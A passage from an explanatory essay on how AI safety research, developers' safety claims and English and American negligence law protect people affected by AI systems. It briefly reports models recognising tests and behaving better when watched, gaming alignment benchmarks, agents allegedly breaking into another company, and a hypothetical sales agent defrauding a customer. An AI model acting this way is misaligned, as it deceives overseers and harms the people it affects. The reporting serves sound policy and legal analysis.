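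Strauss and colleagues also report that only 4% of corporate generative AI papers, and 6% of academic ones, dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, including those on how to make a model faster or cheaper, and not just of the 1,178 safety papers. After dividing the credit for papers with authors at several institutions, they counted 67 corporate papers out of 1,527 and 217 academic papers out of 3,578.

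The study found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients that used none of them. The finance search could include a paper that only tested a model on financial reports. By the study's classification, only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were safety research. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to what safety researchers choose to work on. Some of the raw counts are more worrying. The companies published nine papers on medical settings and six on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. Neither group published a paper on addiction to chatbots or attachment to them, although families had already sued over both.

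The study stops in March 2025, so it misses most of the period when companies began selling AI agents widely. It also excludes system cards, the test reports developers release with new models, and it can't cover companies' unpublished work. Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that Google DeepMind now holds back research for competitive reasons. A company can see how customers use its chatbot and may well study the harm without publishing anything. Users benefit if it then fixes the product, but a hospital choosing between products can't read the unpublished study, and neither can a patient who wants to know what went wrong.

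Deployers are also largely missing from the sample. It includes no hospitals, insurers or benefits offices, and the search terms select for research on language models and other generative systems. Research on the extra-care algorithm or the Dutch benefits model would have been excluded even if one of the five companies had published it.

### What safety research does for affected people

Severe risks fall on bystanders too. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help is an affected person, even if she never used the chatbot. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) includes large-scale terrorism, war and harm from autonomous AI among the catastrophes that the field tries to prevent. A lawsuit would be of little use after most of these, so nearly all protection has to come from prevention. This seems to me a good reason to fund alignment research,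 provided that it lowers the risk, but the research doesn't help an applicant whom software rejects this year.

Alignment training also reduces some everyday harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. A developer can train a model to avoid both, and a model that refuses to help a user harass his former partner protects someone who has no account with the developer. But the training can also hurt people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote work by Weidinger and colleagues, who found that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. For example, a filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse blocks speech from some of the people it was meant to protect.

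Another reply is that no field can study everything. Engineers who test brakes don't study how courts compensate crash victims, and nobody accuses them of neglecting pedestrians. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some merit in this, since separate communities can keep their own methods and get on with concrete work. But they warn that neither community may take responsibility for problems that fall between them. The two fields' aims can also conflict. Jha and colleagues give the example of reducing a model's false statements. Someone worried about misinformation would welcome this, while someone worried about an AI takeover might object to making the model more competent without further precautions.

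Dividing the work between safety and ethics research protects people only if somebody does the ethics research. Silva and Oduro's figures are fairly reassuring on this point. Although safety research grew much faster, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers the conferences accepted. But ethics research might have grown more if safety had attracted less interest, and paper counts can't show where funders' money or ministers' attention went.

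### Third parties in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers can write other people's interests into the rules that they train models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, aimed to make models "aligned with the needs of users and developers". It also aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others", where only the word "others" covers bystanders.

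The October 2026 version of the Model Spec goes further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both ideas resemble Lord Atkin's neighbour principle.

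The people affected by a model don't get a say in how it behaves. Newsroom America describes an arrangement in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. A job applicant whose CV the model reads has no place in that order. If an employer wants candidates who resemble its current staff, faithfulness to intent means doing what the employer asks, while care means reading an unusual CV fairly, and the list of values doesn't settle which takes priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

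OpenAI has also said that its current models do not yet fully meet the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The Spec applies only to OpenAI's own models, so it does not cover an insurer's scoring tool from another supplier.

### Attempts at common ground

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the gap between AI ethics and AI safety research in 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and labelled 95.4% of the papers disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 covered both fields' concerns without connecting them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field.

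The 95.4% figure suggests more hostility to ethics than it shows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the label also covers papers with no occasion to mention ethics, such as one on speeding up interpretability software. The papers were also difficult to score. When the researchers checked 272 of them, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

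A lack of recourse against automated decisions came up only in the ethics papers, and methods for involving affected people in design were almost absent from the safety papers. But the two fields shared several problems. For example, both study what happens when a system is used on data unlike its training data, although safety researchers mainly ask whether its performance drops and ethics researchers ask whether it becomes unfair. A hospital that buys a tool trained on another city's patients needs to know both.

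Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five areas for joint work:

- what tests of AI systems can and cannot establish
- how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other, and who is harmed when they do
- how openly developers should release models, given the risks of misuse and of concentrated power
- whether many AI systems are safe together when each seems safe alone
- how public oversight can work while developers race one another

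The first two would help deployers most directly. The fourth may matter a good deal to job applicants. If hundreds of employers screen with the same model, an error could rule someone out of most of the jobs she applies for instead of just one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from the development or use of AI. Work on hiring bias would then belong to the field as fully as work on bioweapons. They want the same conferences to publish both, and they want AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams. They respond to the worry that catastrophes would then get less attention by arguing that researchers should rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. Work on catastrophes would still come first if it ranks highest by that measure.

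That answer won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how to do the ranking. Anyone who counts a trillion future lives will always put catastrophes first, which is what Müller and Spielkamp object to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves suspect that work on catastrophes would not prevent more harm than other work. Relabelling research won't produce new evidence either, and the share of papers that draw on deployed systems would stay at 3.4%. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also treat accountability as aimed mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed, which they regard as a different goal from preventing harm, so even their broad definition of safety leaves most work on redress to others.

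### A gap in research and a gap in protection

A gap in research can exist without a gap in protection, and vice versa. The first means that nobody has found out how a system treats the people subject to it, and the second means that those people have no safeguard against the harm and no remedy after it.

In face recognition, protection for affected people has lagged behind research. Academics reported racial disparities in face-analysis software in 2018, well before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams based on a face-recognition match. More papers on error rates would probably have done little for him, but the city's later limits on such arrests might have kept him out of jail.

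Deployers can also protect people before research is done. An employer that has a person reread a random sample of rejected applications may catch mistakes that no academic has described. A benefits office that lets people correct their forms before it demands repayment protects them from both bad models and bad officials, even if no one understands the model.

Research matters most when people cannot see the harm done to them, as with the patients whom the extra-care algorithm passed over. These patients depended on a hospital that opened its records, researchers who found the cause, and a developer willing to test a fix. If any one of these had been missing, the patients would probably have gained nothing.

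Strauss and colleagues propose a way to get the records, which is the first step. Firms with high-risk applications would provide privacy-protected logs of what their systems did and details of the model version in use. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. The scheme would also shield firms from some liability in return for sharing, since logs that reveal bias could otherwise be used against them in court. Without careful limits, that protection could make it harder for people to sue when the logs show they were harmed.

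Even if researchers had access to logs, someone would still have to decide what to do about their findings. A university researcher can't switch off a hospital's software, and the developer may be slow to change it. The deployer can stop using the system, change how staff use it or review past decisions. The findings therefore need to reach the deployer, and it needs a reason to act on them even when acting is expensive.

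## What does a claim that a system is safe tell the people it affects?

Deployers often buy a system before any independent researcher has studied it. They have to rely mostly on safety claims, meaning public or contractual statements, usually made by the seller, that a model or system is safe, accurate, fair or low-risk. A hospital may read these claims closely, but its patients will probably never see them and would learn little from them about their own chances of harm.

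System cards, which developers publish with new models, describe safeguards and test results. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks. In a frontier safety framework, the developer of a very capable model sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Vendors also put accuracy figures in their sales material, usually for one product doing one task.

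| Claim | What the developer asserts | About which object | For which use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | It ran certain tests, got certain results and added certain safeguards | One version of a model, sometimes inside the developer's own app | General use and foreseeable misuse |
| Benchmark score | The model got a given share of the tasks right | The model, with the settings used in the test | The tasks in the test |
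| Frontier safety framework | It will add safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability | The developer's own procedures | Mainly the prevention of catastrophes |
| Vendor accuracy figure | The product makes no more than a given share of errors | A finished product, on data the vendor chose | The advertised task |

An employer could read all four for its CV-screening tool and still not know how often the tool gives a low score to someone who would do the job well.

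### From the model to the deployment

A developer's own chatbot comes with filters and instructions that may be missing when another firm reaches the same model through a programming interface. Strauss and colleagues point out that the firm building the application then becomes responsible for safety, and that there is little or no published research on how widely or how well these firms add safeguards. A language model's output also varies a good deal with its instructions and the documents it receives. A system card might correctly report that a model rarely makes offensive remarks about disabled people in conversation, but a reader could infer almost nothing from that about whether recruitment software built on the model marks down a CV with a two-year gap for illness.

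Developers may not see the problem after release either. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations with its model Claude, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not business customers using Claude through the API. Clio therefore left out job applicants whose CVs an employer's software sent to Claude through the API.

Another weakness of benchmarks is that a developer can train a model to do well on them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. She also complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, but a hospital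 comparing two vendors' error rates has a similar problem if each vendor defines an error differently.

### A screening tool that is 99% accurate

Even an accurate figure from the right setting can mislead. Suppose a benefits office screens 200,000 people for fraud, and 1,000 of them have committed it. The vendor truthfully states that its tool flags 90% of people who commit fraud and 1% of honest people. The tool will then flag 900 people who committed fraud and 1,990 who did not, so 69% of the 2,890 people flagged are honest.

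The vendor could also truthfully advertise the tool as 99% accurate, since it sorts 197,910 of the 200,000 people correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would score 99.5%. The mistake is to read "1% of honest people are flagged" as "1% of flagged people are honest". Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 199 to 1, so the 1% of them who are flagged still outnumber the flagged fraudsters.

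Let *p* be the share of people who are true cases, *d* the share of true cases that the tool detects, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags. Then:

Share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The vendor can measure *d* and *f* in its own tests, but *p* depends on where the deployer uses the tool. If half the vendor's test files were fraudulent, only about 1% of the people flagged would have been honest. If a tenth of the benefits office's claimants had committed fraud, 9% of those flagged would be honest. The office can also change *d* and *f* by moving the score at which it flags someone, and then the vendor's published figures no longer apply.

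An overall error rate can also hide which people the tool wrongly flags. Suppose 40,000 of the claimants belong to an ethnic minority and fraud is equally common among them and everyone else. The tool wrongly flags 3% of honest people in the minority and 0.5% of other honest people. The overall rate is still exactly 1%, with 1,990 false flags, but 1,194 of those (three-fifths) are on members of the minority, who make up only a fifth of the claimants.

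As in the Dutch scandal, the harm from wrongly flagging a claimant depends on what the office does next. The vendor's accuracy figure is the same whether an official phones the claimant to ask for a missing document or stops their payments that day.

### What frontier safety frameworks cover

Frontier frameworks deal almost entirely with dangers other than discrimination. Silva and Oduro describe them as converging on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. A typical trigger for extra safeguards is a model's ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. If a developer found that its model ranked Black applicants below White ones with equivalent CVs, a typical framework would not require it to add a safeguard.

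Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. The chip maker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Mandatory review means that somebody has to consider the problem, though it doesn't guarantee a fix.

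Published safety frameworks usually cover risks such as help with weapons rather than discrimination in hiring, so they are not evidence that a model treats a job applicant fairly. There is a reasonable case for this scope. A general model's developer can test for help with weapons before release but may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring, and discrimination law already applies to employers. A rejected applicant therefore has reason to look elsewhere for protection.

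American states have begun to require frameworks by law, still with an emphasis on catastrophe. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

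SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal would not have qualified, although the compensation owed to parents was at least €1.2 billion. The act forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has no matching rule for false statements about bias or accuracy, which general consumer law has to cover.

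A developer may also be free to rewrite the promises in its safety framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Calvin objects that the latest version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

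### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have tested at least one large safety claim in some detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the 186-page report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, but not every risk from AI.

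The argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested could behave better than it would in use. The report treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use of the models than from Anthropic's internal use, so much of its argument concerns work inside the company.

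METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

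The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and in response to its comments METR made only minor wording changes and clarifications and changed some details of method. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but readers of a favourable review published on these terms would have to wonder whether the company would have released an unfavourable one.

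METR's reviews of the reports' sections on automated research are also mixed. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR had much more access to non-public data for the August report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

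The outside reviewers twice accepted the August report's conclusion while doubting part of the case for it. Their findings are useful to governments and to anyone worried about a catastrophe, including bystanders. But a benefit claimant learns nothing from them about whether Claude will misread her circumstances when an official runs her file through it, because neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's reviews covered that kind of error.

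### Action against false claims

Regulators have mostly treated claims about everyday performance as deceptive advertising. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions. At least four major hospitals in the state had been sending the company patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

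Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a critical hallucination rate below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up. To use either figure, a hospital would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe" and whether Pieces counted errors per summary or per sentence. If it counted per summary, its 5.4 million summaries should have contained fewer than 54 severe hallucinations. Texas alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

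Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, and that the settlement was not financial. The company agreed to disclose clearly what such figures mean and how it calculates them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) took the case as a sign of stricter standards in Texas for how companies measure and advertise AI output. Pieces had allegedly misled its hospital customers, so a patient harmed by an invented diagnosis in a summary could benefit from the settlement only indirectly, through a better-informed hospital.

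The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case against IntelliVision Technologies, which sells face-recognition software. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was among the most accurate on the market. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that US government test results undermined the claims, and that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, though it had claimed millions of faces. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system.

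The settlement bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, including across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It doesn't require the software to be equally accurate for everyone. The company can comply by dropping the claim and selling the same product. That wouldn't help a person the software misidentifies, though a careful buyer might notice that the claim is gone.

In August 2025 the FTC also finalised an order against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, and that its underlying model was suited only to academic writing. Teachers and editors use such detectors, but a false result most hurts the writer they accuse of cheating.

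As far as the public record shows, these orders remain in force despite a change of policy. In 2025 the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review all its final orders and seek to modify or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the first result came in December 2025, when the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews.

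The Rytr case was about what customers might do with a product. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* notes that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew its customers were publishing false reviews, or even that they had published any. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep holding companies accountable when they deceive consumers about what their AI can do, which is what it accused IntelliVision and Workado of. The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, still listed the IntelliVision order in January 2026, with no sign that the agency had set it aside. *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), from the law firm Faegre Drinker, gives the order's term as 20 years. The FTC approved Workado's order a month after the Action Plan, when the new policy was already in place.

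The FTC has brought more cases since. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

At least eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Idaho, made broader accusations in consumer-protection suits against OpenAI in October, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The states allege that the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while undermining safety in pursuit of profit. They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. Florida had already sued in June, and California sued in November over a July incident in which OpenAI's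 agents broke into another AI company.

The states have yet to prove any of this. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats, and all the incidents in the eight states' suits may date from before then. But Fortune also reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. The case could become an important test of how much evidence a company needs before it can call a general-purpose chatbot safe, a claim that is harder to check than the numerical one Texas examined in the Pieces case.

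### When the injured person never read the claim

An attorney general or the FTC can act against a misleading claim without showing that anyone believed it and lost money as a result, but an individual who sues usually has to show this. In English law, a person suing for misrepresentation must show that a false statement persuaded her to enter a contract. Claims for careless statements outside a contract also generally require reliance, meaning that the claimant acted on the statement. American law is broadly similar. A hospital that bought software because of the vendor's false claim about its error rate can meet this requirement, but its patient didn't choose the software and probably never heard of the vendor.

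American law sometimes lets a person sue for a physical injury caused by a false statement that only someone else relied on. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a student alleged that a school administrator had molested her. Other school districts had written him glowing references despite, she alleged, knowing of complaints about his sexual misconduct. She had never seen the references, but the Supreme Court of California let her sue those districts because the school that hired him had relied on them. A patient injured because a hospital trusted a vendor's false accuracy figure could make a similar argument. A rejected job applicant probably couldn't, because she has suffered no physical harm.

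Safety claims can serve as evidence for a person the system harms. In a negligence case, the court asks what risks the defendant knew about or ought to have foreseen. A developer that reported in a system card that its model misreads some dialects can't easily deny that it knew, and neither can an employer that received the card. Warnings can also be evidence of what a defendant knew. After the state police's warning on the Robert Williams match, Detroit could hardly argue that nobody had explained the limits of face recognition.

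A boast may be useful evidence, since a vendor that advertises "zero bias" evidently knows that bias is a risk its customers care about. A vague warning, such as a chatbot's notice that it can make mistakes, proves much less because it doesn't establish that the developer knew of any particular fault. Defendants can also use safety claims. For example, a hospital may argue that it acted reasonably because it trusted its vendor's published figures.

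This gives developers an incentive to keep their test results private, as Workday has done with its bias tests. Published results give future claimants evidence that a developer might otherwise never have to hand over. Laws that require publication reduce this incentive, but the state frontier laws require it mainly for catastrophic risks.

The UnitedHealth members are in a stronger position than most affected people because they can sue on their insurer's written promise about who would make decisions. An applicant ranked by a CV tool usually has no such promise. Unless a statute gives her a claim, she has to show that the employer or the developer owed her a duty of care, whatever their advertising said.

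## When does a deployer owe a duty of care under existing law?

English courts mostly decide whether a duty of care exists by asking whether they have already found one in the same kind of relationship. This helps a patient whose hospital uses AI, because the law has long required hospitals to take reasonable care of their patients. It is much less help to a job applicant whom a CV tool ranks last, because English law has no settled duty to assess applications carefully.

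### Caparo and Robinson

In 1984 Caparo Industries took over Fidelity, an electrical goods maker. Caparo later sued Fidelity's auditors, alleging that the audited accounts had shown a profit when Fidelity had made a loss. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) the House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty of care to a company deciding whether to buy shares. Lord Bridge said that a duty requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the parties (lawyers call this "proximity"), and a situation in which it is fair, just and reasonable to impose one. Many lawyers, and some judges, came to treat these three requirements as a test for every negligence case.

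In the UK Supreme Court's *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), Lord Reed said that judges deciding whether a duty of care exists should start from decided cases. Elizabeth Robinson, who was 76, was walking along a shopping street in Huddersfield when two police officers and a suspected drug dealer knocked her down in a struggle and fell on top of her. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim, partly because it thought it unfair to make the police liable to individuals for how they catch criminals. Decided cases already establish that motorists owe a duty to other road users, manufacturers to consumers, employers to employees and doctors to patients, and Lord Reed considered it a mistake to reopen such a duty because it seems unfair in a particular case.

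If no decided case covers the situation, the court looks for cases that share its legally important features and extends the law in small steps. It considers fairness when deciding whether to take such a step. Robinson won because the officers had injured her, a passer-by, through their own actions and should have foreseen the danger.

Under this approach, a hospital can't escape its duty by arguing that it would be unfair to burden a promising technology. A job applicant who persuades the judge that software treated her badly still needs a precedent, or something close to one, to establish a duty.

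### The Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied this method to AI in the legal statement it published in July 2026. The statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales, and doesn't bind any court. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so a judge hearing a novel AI claim may well start with this one.

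The Taskforce concluded that using AI often makes little difference to whether a duty of care exists. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty whether she reads a scan with software or with the naked eye. A delivery firm that lets software plan its drivers' routes presumably owes other road users as much care as it did before. The Taskforce found it harder to say when companies further up the supply chain owe a duty.

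An AI system can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. In the Taskforce's view, this also means that nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's careless work even if the employer did nothing wrong, but it requires a person who did something wrong. If a recruiter uses a CV tool carelessly, the employer is still vicariously liable for any wrong the recruiter commits.

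A victim can be worse off when software replaces an employee. Suppose a warehouse company's forklift driver carelessly runs into a visitor. The company is liable even if it hired and trained him well. If software drives the forklift, the company owes the visitor the same duty, but she has to show that someone was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the software, unless she can sue the manufacturer over a defective product.

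### Hospitals and non-delegable duties

Patients are in a stronger position because hospitals owe them a non-delegable duty, which stays with the hospital even when it gives the work to someone else. The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) that buys a diagnostic tool from another company. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the health care the trust has taken responsibility for. The patient therefore doesn't need to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

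Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that this analysis is new. The Taskforce's January consultation draft dealt only with vicarious liability. The final version also says that a trust that has paid a patient may claim a contribution from whoever was really at fault, such as the tool's developer. Employers owe their employees a similar non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, so the warehouse's staff are better protected from its forklift than a visitor is.

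The law is less clear when nobody was at fault. The leading case on non-delegable duties, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. One of Lord Sumption's conditions was that the contractor had been negligent in the very task the authority had delegated to it. On that view, the authority had a duty to ensure that reasonable care was taken, but did not guarantee that the lesson would be safe.

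If a tool misses a tumour because its developer ignored bad test results for one type of scanner, the trust is liable under *Woodland*. If no competent developer could have prevented the miss, the patient would probably lose under the same case. The Taskforce's example, as Mandagere sets it out, doesn't settle the matter, because in it the trust blames a defect on the developer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reads the statement more broadly. Its *AI and liability* (2026) says that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the organisation had to guard against, even if the organisation wasn't negligent in allowing the AI's use. A court may eventually have to choose between these readings, and the choice matters because machine-learning systems can go wrong without anyone being careless.

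### What the Taskforce left out

The statement excludes issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, as well as data protection, competition law, intellectual property and a few other subjects. An NHS trust is a public body, so the exclusion for public authorities can't cover everything they do with AI. It presumably concerns official powers, such as deciding who gets a benefit or whom to investigate for fraud. The Dutch childcare benefits affair and the arrest of Robert Williams, two of the best-documented AI scandals, involved such powers, and the statement gives little guidance on how English law would treat either.

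Existing cases suggest that benefit claimants would struggle to establish a duty of care. In *Rowley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2007), a mother and her children claimed that the Child Support Agency had mishandled the maintenance owed by the children's father. The Court of Appeal held that the agency owed them no duty of care, largely because Parliament had already provided other ways to challenge its decisions and enforce payment. A court could easily reach the same conclusion about a benefits office whose software wrongly flags a claimant. The claimant would then have to rely on appeals, public law (which controls how officials use their powers) or data protection law.

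### Lost money, distress and other people's crimes

Judges have long been wary of claims for pure economic loss. In 1977 the House of Lords encouraged courts to presume a duty whenever harm was foreseeable, unless there was a policy reason against it. Lord Reed recalled in *Robinson* that the courts then struggled to contain liability, especially for economic loss and for the conduct of public authorities, until they gave up that approach. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic statement of their fear in 1931, when he warned against exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". For example, a driver who crashes in a tunnel may injure one person and make ten thousand others late for work. German law reaches a similar result through its civil code, whose main negligence provision protects life, health, property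 and similar rights but not wealth in general.

Under one exception in English law, established in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a person who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to someone who reasonably relies on it. But a tool that scores CVs sends the score to the employer, and the applicant may never see it, let alone rely on it.

Her best precedent is probably *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that a company owed a duty of care to a former salesman when it wrote him a reference. The reference was so damaging that another insurer refused to hire him. A CV score likewise goes to a prospective employer and can make an applicant lose the chance of a job. But the company had worked with Spring, whereas the vendor of a CV tool has never dealt with the applicant. The employer that rejects her also differs from the writer of a reference,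 because it is making its own decision about whom to hire. Extending *Spring* to either the vendor or the employer would be a fairly large step for a court.

Negligence law also gives little protection against emotional harm. A claimant normally needs a recognised psychiatric illness, so the humiliation of a false fraud accusation isn't enough. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors generally owe no duty to protect a patient's family from the psychiatric effects of witnessing a death that medical negligence caused. If a hospital's AI tool misses a man's heart disease and his daughter later watches him die of it, his estate may have a claim, but she can't recover for her own psychiatric illness.

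Strangers can recover damages if the deployer itself injures them physically, as the officers injured Robinson. Recovery is much harder if a third person did the harm and the deployer failed to stop it. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang the emergency number shortly before her former partner murdered her, and the police responded slowly. The Supreme Court held that the police owed her no duty of care. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant created the source of danger. The Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a company could owe a duty on this basis if it knowingly released AI that was dangerous when misused and lacked suitable safeguards. But it expected such cases to be rare, and compared the developer of a general-purpose system to a manufacturer of knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misusing a powerful model could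 do far more damage than misusing a knife.

### Ramakrishnan's case for a wider duty

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School makes a proposal that would close part of this gap. He broadly supports using negligence to govern foundation models in the United States, but he wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves "in a manner closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing". To decide which behavior counts, courts would borrow from criminal law and from the intentional torts, which are civil wrongs, such as fraud, that a person commits on purpose.

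Fraud shows the problem most clearly. A man who lies to an elderly woman to get her savings must repay her even though her loss is only financial, because the law compensates such losses much more readily when someone caused them deliberately. Suppose an AI agent, told to raise a company's sales, tells her the same lie without any human intending it. She has no human fraudster to sue, and if she sues the company for negligence, it can argue that her loss is purely economic. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, that defence would fail. She would still have to prove carelessness, though in clear cases he would let a jury infer it from the model's behaviour.

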